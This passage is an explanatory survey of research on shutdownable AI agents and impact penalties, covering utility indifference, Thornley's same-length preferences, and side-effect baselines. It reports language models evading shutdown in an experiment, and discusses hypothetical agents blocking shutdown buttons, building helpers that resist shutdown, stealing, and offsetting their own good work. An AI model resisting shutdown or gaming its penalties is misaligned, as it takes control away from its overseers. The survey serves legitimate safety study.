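EU(resist) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.6

A maximiser resists unless the penalty for resisting exceeds 2.6. If a full run were worth 100 instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 43.1. Designers who don't know what the agent values can't know how large to make the penalty.

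### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that planned to betray people would first take control of the detonator. But if it valued its own destruction as highly as success, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

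Armstrong gets this result by adding a compensating term to the utility function. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to some event. Let E₁ be those in which the event then happens, E₀ those in which it doesn't, and U the average utility of a set of worlds, weighted by probability. The new utility function v is

v = u in the worlds of E₀

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) in the worlds of E₁

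The average of v is now U(E₀) whether or not the event happens, so the agent gains nothing by changing the event's probability. In the shutdown case, if the agent allows early shutdown, U(E₁) is 2 and U(E₀) is 10, so it receives 8 in compensation when shutdown happens. If it resists, U(E₁) is 1 and U(E₀) is 9, so the compensation is again 8. Allowing shutdown is therefore worth 10 and resisting is worth 9, whatever the probability of shutdown. The designers need to be able to modify u, but they don't need to understand it.

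Under the same formula, such an agent may act as if shutdown will never come, because it values each action only by U(E₀), the action's average utility in the worlds without shutdown. Suppose a quick job is worth 5 whether or not shutdown comes, while a long job is worth 6 if the agent can finish it and nothing otherwise. If the chance of shutdown is 0.99, the long job is worth only 0.06 on average, so a maximiser takes the quick one. The indifferent agent still values the long job at 6 and takes it. It also has no reason to repair a loose wire in its own shutdown button, since the wire matters only if someone presses the button.

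In *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this "effective disbelief" and show that designers can use it deliberately. If an agent receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, no bet can change what it gets in that case, so it will bet on tails at any odds, as an agent certain of tails would. They prove that the two agents behave alike as long as neither can influence the event.

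They also use compensation to change an agent's reward function partway through its work. Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Because it earns reward for each drink, it gives everyone a wristband. To prevent this, the robot receives a corrective reward when it moves from the door to the bar, which cancels whatever it stood to gain from extra wristbands. With this correction, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

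These methods are fragile if the agent can modify itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting its corrective reward, so it has no incentive to keep it. Armstrong thinks an indifferent AI would normally remain indifferent as it improved itself, but warns that it might undermine the method's purpose in other ways, such as by raising the value of betrayal in worlds where the event never arises. He also suggests making the event a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays fixed and the AI can't discover in advance that one result is impossible. If it did, it would have no worlds with that result to average over.

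### Why Thornley gives up complete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown. In one of them, the agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
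- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers higher chances of better lotteries.
- It is indifferent to moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself.

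A safe agent would therefore need to have no preference about when shutdown comes. Two other theorems, one by Nate Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, imply that this will rarely happen. Suppose an agent that values paperclips is indifferent between making five in a short run and seven in a long run. One more paperclip in the long run would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and one more in the short run would give it a reason to seek shutdown.

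Both of these theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that if it has no preference between two options, slightly improving one will make it prefer that one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up that assumption. A person might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent this, because pistachio would need the same utility as two flavours with different utilities. But an agent can still behave this way, and Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

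Thorstad objects that the theorem about the button describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it obeyed. He compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. On this view, the theorem shows that shutdown is hard to secure only if we also assume that the agent cares little about what people want.

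Thornley calls his proposal a third line of defence, in case designers fail to make either an agent that always does what people want or one that is reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks even this aversion is hard to train, because what counts as resisting depends on human preferences. For example, an agent that manipulates its user to avoid early shutdown is resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't count.

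An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, partly supports each side. They told thirteen language models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Clear requests seem to matter a great deal, as Thorstad says, but a safeguard that doesn't depend on the wording of a request would still be useful.

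### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley would train agents to satisfy a condition that he calls POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". It has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. If the agent values paperclips, it prefers a trajectory with seven paperclips to one with five when both are the same length. When their lengths differ, it has no preference between them, however many more paperclips one contains. Designers can define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. A robot hit by a car then counts as still running, so it still has reason to look before crossing the road.

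Critics of incomplete preferences point to "money pumps", series of trades in which some agents with such preferences end up paying for an option they could have had for free. An agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for his purpose it only matters whether designers can train an agent to do it.

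Another worry is that an agent that chooses at random between lengths will sometimes resist shutdown at random. In practice, though, every action leaves some probability of each length rather than fixing one, because resistance can fail and operators can change their minds. Thornley argues that a competent agent will never assign a length zero probability, because no later evidence could then raise that probability. Lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths count as "same-length lotteries", even if one makes a long run far more likely than another does.

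### From incomplete preferences to neutrality

The proof first uses three further conditions to extend POST from trajectories to lotteries. First, the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. Second, its preferences never form a cycle. Third, if it has any preference between lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it prefers one lottery to another whenever the first is very probably better and certainly not worse.

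The first of these conditions rules out preferences between lotteries that have no lengths in common. Thornley rules out preferences between partly overlapping ones with an example. Suppose an agent earns money for its user, and three states of the world are equally probable:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
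| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each lottery earns more than the one below it in two states and differs from it in length in the third, and F compares with A in the same way. If two states in three count as "very probably", the agent would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down to F, and then F to A, which is a cycle. Larger tables give the same result for any stricter standard. The agent can therefore have preferences only between same-length lotteries.

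The next condition is that an agent that lacks a preference between several lotteries won't pay to shift probability between them. For example, someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents this. If a robot is equally willing to fetch either of two identical cups of coffee, its trainers will discourage it from spending the user's money to make itself more likely to fetch one of them.

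Neutrality follows once each lottery is split up by length. If X and Y are same-length lotteries, and the agent finds X at least as good as Y for every length and better for some length, it always chooses X. In the shutdown case:

| | Utility if short | Utility if long | Chance of long run | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Resist | 1 | 9 | 0.95 | 8.6 |

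The neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so gives it 2 rather than 1 in a short run and 10 rather than 9 in a long run. Resisting would only shift probability from short runs to long ones, and the agent won't give up any value for that. Raising the value of the long run to 100 wouldn't change its choice, because resisting would still lower the value by 1 at each length.

Two more conditions turn this into a general result. First, the agent must never choose an option that it likes less than another available one. Second, compared with resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it must be better for at least one length and worse for none. Thornley expects the second condition to hold almost always, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals.

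Much of the proof depends on the condition about costly shifts. Incomplete preferences alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent that can't rank short and long runs might also fail to rank one mixture of them against another with slightly less reward, and would then sometimes resist shutdown at random. Thornley's argument that training removes this behaviour is plausible, but it is a prediction about training rather than part of the proof.

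### An agent that ignores the chance of shutdown

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose one action earns $1 immediately and nothing later, while another earns only $3 later. The first is better if shutdown comes early, and the second is better if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley adds assumptions that make utilities comparable across lengths. The agent must maximise expected utility among lotteries of the same length, have transitive preferences, and be indifferent to replacing part of a lottery with something equally good.

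The designers then set the exchange rate between lengths. They train the agent to be indifferent between two even gambles, one between a short run with $1 and a long run with nothing, the other between a short run with nothing and a long run with $1. An extra dollar then adds the same utility at either length. The result is a condition that Thornley calls Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses the lottery with the highest total

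u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + …

where Xᵢ is what the lottery X yields given the i-th possible length, and uᵢ is the utility function for that length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the total.

Investing scores 0 + 3 and taking the money immediately scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests. The proof connects the two options through intermediate lotteries. Investing gives utilities (0, 3), which are better than (0, 2.5) at one length and equal at the other. The exchange rate makes the agent indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1.25, 1.25), which is better than (1, 1) at both lengths. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the money.

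A neutral agent behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes, although its actual beliefs can be accurate. The designers can choose the fixed odds it appears to assume. If a dollar in a short run counts nine times as much as a dollar in a long one, taking the money scores 9 + 1 and investing scores 0 + 3, so the agent takes the money, as a maximiser would if early shutdown were 90% likely. Armstrong's compensation in effect gives short runs no weight, so his agent starts long jobs it will almost certainly never finish. Thornley counts this difference as an advantage of his proposal, along with a training method that lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

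### Resistance as a by-product

An agent can block its own shutdown without giving anything up. Thornley imagines a neutral agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of its only shutdown button. Building elsewhere would make fewer paperclips, so the agent would have to give up paperclips to allow shutdown. He replies that this resistance is accidental, and that if there were several separate shutdown mechanisms, the agent would be very unlikely to block them all by chance. That seems right for a factory, but less so for a project large enough to disturb everything around it.

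By-products matter more when the class of outcome is an ordinary side effect. Thornley notes that similar conditions could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. Suppose they make the parcel robot neutral about whether the vase breaks. Given that the vase stays intact, the robot delivers with probability 0.97 (0.60/0.62) on the fast route and 0.89 on the careful route. Given that the vase breaks, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.50. The fast route is better in both cases, so the neutral robot takes it and breaks the vase with probability 0.38. The robot won't give up any deliveries to break the vase or to save it.

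The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original agent would probably have to run a training process, and people could watch for that more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

### Reasoning from unlikely suppositions

A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. It must therefore suppose things it considers improbable, such as that it resists shutdown and is shut down early anyway. Thorstad likens this to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. That argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

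Thornley responds to a similar example by arguing that the reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the two situations. The taxpayer would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

Thorstad's stronger point is that neutrality makes an agent less useful. In a gridworld where pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five, a neutral agent presses it only about half the time, even if the longer run would let it collect vastly more coins. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents and language models to be neutral, but they measure usefulness separately for each run length, so their measure leaves out this loss. The loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that extends its run whenever doing so brings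 enough reward will also resist shutdown whenever doing so brings enough reward. Operators would have to decide for themselves when a longer run is worthwhile.

The suppositions can also carry information. If the agent resists and survives, this may be evidence that it is powerful and can therefore achieve more. Suppose that, for this reason, a long run after resisting is worth 13 instead of 9. Resisting is still worse for short runs (1 versus 2) but is now better for long ones (13 versus 10). Neutrality no longer determines the choice, and an agent that simply adds the utilities resists, because resisting totals 14 and not resisting totals 12.

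Thornley thinks such cases will rarely matter. Surviving without resisting would also be good news for the agent, because it would suggest that people are willing to let it continue, and he expects agents to be less certain about people's willingness than about their own power. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would also be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. A neutral agent would therefore choose the feeble attempt, which in his example raises its chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001. These replies depend on what the agent believes, so they are weaker than the proof for the ordinary case.

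The agent can also profit from deciding in advance which long runs will occur. In another of Thornley's examples, which he adapts from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss leads to three possible results:

| | Short run, $2 | Long run, $2 | Long run, $5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Build a helper robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The helper resists shutdown only when a long run would be profitable. Short runs earn $2 either way, but the average for long runs rises from $2.50 to $3.33, so a neutral agent builds the helper if doing so is free. If the agent gives short and long runs equal weight, it won't pay more than about $0.42 for the helper. After the toss, the agent wouldn't pay to resist shutdown whatever the result, so the problem arises only if it can commit itself or a helper beforehand. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive, and the cheapest ones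 to be easy for people to notice. A related problem, trammelling, can occur even when the total probability of each class stays fixed.

A neutral agent can also be reckless, since the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Early shutdown is 99% likely if the agent steals and 1% likely if it works honestly. Honest work would therefore bring the user about $100 on average, and theft about $3, but the agent steals because theft brings in an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley's remedy is to shut the agent down, which it won't resist, and retrain it to count the theft as a loss, though someone still has to notice the theft and know that it was wrong.

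## The case that no penalty can do without human values

Impact penalties depend on human judgement, and so does retraining a neutral agent that steals. The parcel robot reliably took the careful route when its penalty counted only the vase, but the designers had to know that the vase mattered. Sceptics argue that every workable penalty will need such knowledge.

### Three demands in conflict

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any impact measure can be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and still leave the agent able to do useful work. He says he hasn't proved this, but he wants anyone who proposes a measure to explain how it avoids the conflict between all three goals.

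A penalty can easily meet two of the demands. Suppose the task utility lies between 0 and 1 and inaction earns 0. A penalty of 2 on everything except inaction uses no information about values and prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause by acting, but the agent never does anything. A penalty of zero also uses no information about values and allows all useful work, but it doesn't prevent any catastrophes.

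Shah's argument for the conflict uses AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People could have valued human superiority at Go so highly that AlphaGo's victory would have been a catastrophe. The program's physical effects at the moment of victory would have been the same as they were in the actual world. A measure that ignores values must therefore treat both cases the same, so it either allows the catastrophe in the imagined world or blocks harmless work in ours.

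Turner replied that human goals don't have this form. An agent that wins at Go leaves people able to beat it later, if only by switching it off, whereas real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals. Another participant suggested a more realistic goal with this form, which is never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Such suffering might leave everyone's options intact. Turner doubted that people's basic goals include such an absolute rule, and thought simulated suffering was a separate problem.

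The AlphaGo argument seems sound as a claim about all possible values, but a designer only has to deal with the values people actually have. So the dispute is about whether the outcomes people would call catastrophes share some feature, such as a loss of options, that an agent can detect without knowing why people care.

### Toxic waste and harmless waste

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives an example where the size of an effect is a poor measure of its harm. An AI runs a chemical plant and is rewarded in proportion to its production rate. The designers don't know all the reactions that could make the product, so they penalise the mass of waste the plant releases, relative to a plant that is switched off. The AI then looks for a reaction with high output and little waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release only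 something harmless, such as oxygen.

Suppose two reactions each earn a reward of 10. One releases 1 tonne of toxic waste and the other 3 tonnes of oxygen. Under a penalty of μ per tonne released, the toxic reaction is worth 10 − μ and the harmless one 10 − 3μ. The AI prefers the toxic reaction when μ is between 0 and 10 and shuts the plant down when μ is above 10, so no value of μ makes it prefer the harmless reaction.

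If the harmless reaction earned 12, the AI would choose it for any μ below 1. But it would do so because of the extra production. It would choose the same reaction if that reaction's 3 tonnes were toxic and the other's 1 tonne were harmless.

A neutral penalty also discourages good side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. People would want it to do this, but a penalty on any change to the environment gives it a reason not to. Lindner and colleagues accept that very good side effects may be rare.

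The reward a designer really wants can be divided into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its environment. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the environmental part. AUP could come closer if designers chose auxiliary goals that reflected which side effects they minded. But they would then have to specify those goals correctly for every situation, and they turned to a penalty because that is difficult.

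### Side effects and intended consequences

Sceptics on the Alignment Forum have also argued that nobody can separate side effects from intended consequences without knowing what people want. Suppose a robot waters a lawn, and the water makes the grass grow but also makes the neighbour's cellar damp. Only the owner's wishes make the growth the intended consequence and the damp a side effect.

Defining a side effect as any change unnecessary to the objective doesn't solve the problem, because people may want some of those changes. If a robot watering a lawn is rewarded for soil moisture, it can earn its reward without the grass growing. A penalty on unnecessary change would therefore penalise the growth the owner wanted, and the robot would score higher by watering soil in which nothing grows.

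Anything an AI does causes countless physical changes. Coarse-graining can remove many of them from the penalty, but a participant in the same discussion argued that choosing which differences to keep requires much of the same human input as teaching the agent what people value. Once people have supplied that input, the agent could use the values directly and would no longer need the penalty. The participant called this an impression rather than a settled belief.

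Turner makes a related argument about measures that do include values. If a measure reliably scored how good or bad every change was, designers could reverse its sign and have an agent maximise the result. Building such a measure would therefore be as hard as giving an agent the right goals. Some impact-measure researchers accept a lower standard, letting a measure use some information about values if it is easier to build than a full account of them.

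### Asking people

An agent can ask people which changes they mind. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent has a list of features of its environment and is uncertain whether it may alter some of them. It first tries to plan its task without altering any of the uncertain features. If it can't, it asks a person which ones it may change, then plans again. It can ask about only a few features at a time, so it picks the questions that limit its regret, meaning how much worse it might do than if it had known the answers.

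A robot that must push a box across a room would go around the rug without asking, and would ask only if the rug covered every route. This needs far fewer questions than asking about each feature in advance. A later version detects when a task can't be done without unwanted changes, and then stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider stopping unsuitable when the user would rather have the task done with as little damage as possible. The method also can't protect anything missing from the list of features.

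Lindner and colleagues suggest using an impact penalty to decide when to ask for feedback, so that a high value would prompt a question instead of automatically counting against the action. In the plant, the AI would ask about the 3 tonnes of waste and learn that it was oxygen. But if the threshold depended on mass, the AI might never ask about the single toxic tonne.

Agents also have to learn to ask when an instruction is unclear. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers trained small tool-using agents on examples of what not to do. None of the trained agents learned to ask when a new task left it unclear which contact the user meant. The paper concludes, in line with earlier work, that training has to include examples of asking.

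### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Asking people what they want takes their time, and they may forget to mention what they take for granted. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) propose that a robot can learn what people want from the state of its environment, without asking. People have usually been acting there before the robot arrives, so the environment already reflects their preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a clean carpet beside a paved path. The robot can infer that people have avoided the carpet, and that it should too.

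The algorithm of Shah and colleagues, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for T steps, and that she usually but not always takes the better action. For each possible set of preferences θ, it calculates the probability that she would have left the world in the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀|θ) = sum over all pasts that end in s₀ of p(past|θ)

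It looks for the θ that maximises this probability, weighted by how plausible each θ was beforehand. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of Alice's inferred reward and the reward its designers specified.

A simplified case shows where the information comes from. Suppose Alice has crossed a room 20 times, and on each crossing she would break the vase with probability 0.1 if she didn't care about it and 0.001 if she did. The vase survives all 20 crossings with probability 0.12 if she doesn't care and 0.98 if she does, so finding it intact is about eight times as probable if she cares. After 40 crossings the ratio is 65. If her route never went near the vase, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing from finding it intact.

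Shah and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds. In one, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery within ten steps. Alice started with two batteries, and one is left when the robot arrives. The robot's specified reward is only for reaching a purple door. Relative reachability and a simpler penalty on changed features both treated use of the battery as a side effect, so agents with those penalties let the train stop. The RLSP robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the battery. A neutral penalty discourages beneficial side effects of this kind. RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because that explained the missing one almost as well.

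The penalties did better in another test, in which the vase was on the robot's route but far from Alice's. RLSP gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it. With either penalty, the robot left it intact. When RLSP was uncertain where Alice had started, it took into account routes on which she could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

If T is too small, the algorithm learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If T is too large, the algorithm still learns what to avoid but underestimates what Alice wants done. For example, if she collected only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that she probably didn't care much for apples.

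All of this relied on a known model of the environment and on features that the researchers wrote by hand. Shah and colleagues add that a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. They also point out that some of the conditions people need most aren't the result of human effort. The atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of what people do, so RLSP wouldn't infer that people want it there. This hardly matters for a household robot, but it would matter for a system that could change the atmosphere.

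### Learning a penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues instead have the agent learn a separate penalty for side effects after deployment. The agent collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't met, and plans again with that model. The feedback can be a penalty signal, approval of an action, a correction or a demonstration, or the agent can explore for itself.

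The agent reduces side effects as far as it can while losing no more task reward than the user's slack allows. Because the learned penalty isn't added to the task reward, nobody has to put minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug on the same scale. The limit on lost reward also guarantees a level of performance on the task.

The learned penalty can only be as good as the feedback, which may come from an unrepresentative set of situations. The agent's description of the world must also be detailed enough to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. If the description doesn't record where the rug is, feedback can't teach the robot to avoid the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the method to side effects that appear immediately and are undesirable but not catastrophic. An agent that learns by exploring has to cause some of the damage before it learns to avoid it.

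In an experiment with language models, information about harm reduced harmful favours without reducing cooperation. The agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) could do favours that harmed a team that wasn't present. Penalising harmful favours made cooperation safer, but partly by reducing it. The researchers then tried an automatic check that reported downstream errors. When the check listed the files the agents had edited, harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 25.5%, and the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5%. When it identified the exact code that had broken a test, harmful favours fell to 20.7% and the overall rate rose to 87%.

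These results fit the sceptics' view that agents can be both safer and more useful if they know which effects are bad. But the tests already recorded what counted as an error, and most things people value have no such test.

### A safeguard while values are uncertain

Defenders reply that a rough penalty is most useful before the agent has learned what people want. Turner argues that designers need impact measures because value learning may fail. If the measure relied on the same learned values, one mistake could make both fail. On this view, the penalty weight reflects how much the designers distrust the reward, and they can lower the weight as evidence accumulates. An AI might start with laundry and dishes and take on work with larger effects only once it understood people better.

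The chemical plant example supports this reply more than it first seems to. Suppose that, as far as the AI knows, each reaction's waste has an even chance of being toxic. The reaction with 1 tonne of waste then releases half a tonne of toxic waste on average, and the one with 3 tonnes releases 1.5. Penalising mass is therefore sensible until someone tells the AI which waste is toxic.

After that, the penalty becomes an obstacle. If the AI learns to subtract 2 for each tonne of toxic waste, the toxic reaction is worth 8 − μ and the harmless one is worth 10 − 3μ. The AI switches to the harmless reaction only when μ falls below 1. Such a penalty therefore has to weaken as the AI comes to rely on learned values, and the designers must judge when the AI has learned enough.

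Defenders also aim to prevent only catastrophes, not minor harms such as a broken vase. Sceptics answer that an agent that avoids only catastrophes would be unsafe for ordinary jobs, where smaller harms matter. They also describe a catastrophe in which the world changes ever faster, people depend on AI to keep up, and they gradually lose the ability to choose where the world is going. This might happen without any one agent having an unusually large effect. AI that helped people through such a period by improving institutions and negotiating agreements might change the world just as much. Turner thinks limiting each agent's impact could at least slow the process.

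To prove their case, sceptics would have to show that every value-free measure lenient enough to allow useful work also allows some catastrophe. Turner has asked for an example of a disaster that such a measure would count as low impact, and warns that researchers have previously been wrong to call problems with these measures impossible to solve. Shah replies that failing to think of counterexamples is weak evidence, and that defenders need an argument covering all cases. Defenders would also have to show that the agent can still do worthwhile work. Shah doubts, for example, that AUP could let an agent design a robot to care for elderly people without also permitting a catastrophic plan for some other goal.

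Those who defend the penalty as a temporary safeguard need only show that larger changes tend to be worse when the agent knows little about people's values, and that the penalty prevents more harm than it causes before the agent learns those values. Those who would rely on learned values alone have to show that an agent can recognise a serious harm before causing it, even when nobody's past behaviour reveals that it matters, as with the distant vase.

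## Whether an agent should undo its own effects

An impact penalty is useful as a temporary safeguard only if it prevents more harm than it causes. It can cause harm by giving the agent a reason to reverse its own good work. An agent can lower its penalty by changing less, or by changing something and then undoing the change, which researchers call offsetting.

### A cure that the agent cancels

Suppose a patient has a 0.9 chance of dying, and an agent's cure lowers it to 0.1. If the agent must restore the original probability, it has to add 0.8 to the chance of death. The cured patient survives with probability 0.9, so the agent has to kill a patient who survives with probability 0.8/0.9, or 8/9.

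An ordinary penalty can have the same result without an explicit rule to restore the odds. Suppose the agent earns 1 for giving the cure and loses μ times the change in the probability of death. Curing the patient and then doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8μ, while following the cure by killing eight survivors in nine is worth 1. The agent therefore prefers to kill at any μ above zero, and a heavier penalty strengthens this preference. Arbital describes a larger-scale case in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's annual death statistics constant.

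Recording the cause of death removes the agent's reason to kill but doesn't give it a reason not to. The cure alone moves 0.8 of probability from "dead of cancer" to "alive", while the cure followed by killing moves the same 0.8 from "dead of cancer" to "killed by the agent". The two plans therefore have equal penalties, whether the penalty is the largest difference or the sum of squared differences.

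The parcel robot would also offset if it earned its reward on delivery and could take the parcel back afterwards. On the careful route, it could restore the default distribution exactly by taking back seven in eight of the parcels it delivers with the vase intact. On the fast route, it breaks more vases, which it can't mend, so the largest difference never falls below 0.18. For any μ above about 0.56, the penalty therefore protects the vase by making the robot take the careful route, but the robot is of little use because it then undoes most of its deliveries.

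### The conveyor belt and the open door

Krakovna and colleagues gave the standard example in their 2018 paper. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and an agent earns a reward for taking it off. The penalty compares the world with one where the agent did nothing, in which the vase soon breaks. If the agent leaves the rescued vase alone, it is penalised for the difference at every later step. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, and it keeps the reward it has already received.

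Offsetting is sometimes useful. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. Closing the door undoes the agent's earlier action, as putting the vase back on the belt does, but in this case the owner would want the agent to do it.

Krakovna and colleagues separate the two cases by asking whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent took the vase off the belt to save it, so undoing the rescue would defeat the purpose. It opened the door only to get out, and the resulting draught was not part of the objective. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* explains why a penalty doesn't make this distinction. Designers want a task done for its consequences, but they usually reward an event that signals completion, such as the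 removal of the vase. They can't assign a reward to every consequence, and the penalty treats an unrewarded consequence like any other change.

### Where the comparison starts

Whether an agent has a reason to offset depends largely on the baseline. Researchers have mainly used three:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state that the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
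- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about why the environment suits people's goals. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the environment's initial state already suits those goals. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way will make the environment suit them. For the stepwise baseline, it is that these processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do when they respond to a robot.

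The starting-state baseline counts every change since the start, including the movement of a clock's hands. This gives the agent a reason to interfere by stopping changes it didn't cause. In an example from the 2018 paper, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't return to the starting state, so it has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline removes this reason, because the customer would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

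The stepwise baseline removes the agent's reason to put the rescued vase back. It penalises the agent at most once for taking the vase off the belt, because at the next step the vase is off the belt in the baseline too.

But the stepwise baseline also misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole when the penalty for that action is calculated. When the vase later hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

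| Baseline | Offsetting | Interference | Delayed effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Possible when the agent can undo its work | Yes | Counted when they appear |
| Inaction | Yes, both harmful and useful | No, if nothing happens by chance | Counted when they appear |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | Missed |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | No | Predicted, but with no credit for preventing them later |

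The starting-state baseline doesn't encourage the agent to put the vase back on the belt, since the vase was whole at the start and would break there. But under this baseline, an agent that earns a single reward for carrying a box across a room would have a reason to carry it back.

All the inaction baselines need a sensible definition of "doing nothing". On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise baseline would include a crash at every moment, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. They want the baseline to be a safe policy, which an expert may need to design.

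In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead say that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. This makes sense for the sushi customer but works badly for a driver, whose job is to prevent the default outcome at every moment.

### Simulating the future of each action

Rollouts are meant to correct for the delayed effects that the stepwise baseline misses. The agent uses a model of its environment to simulate two futures, one in which it takes the action and one in which it does nothing. In both, it does nothing after that first step. If the action is dropping a vase, the vase breaks only in the first future.

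Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step. This is simple to calculate but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later steps. For each source of value x, such as an auxiliary goal, the rollout value of a state s is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is s itself, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing, and V is how much of x the agent could attain from each one. The penalty uses the difference between the two rollout values.

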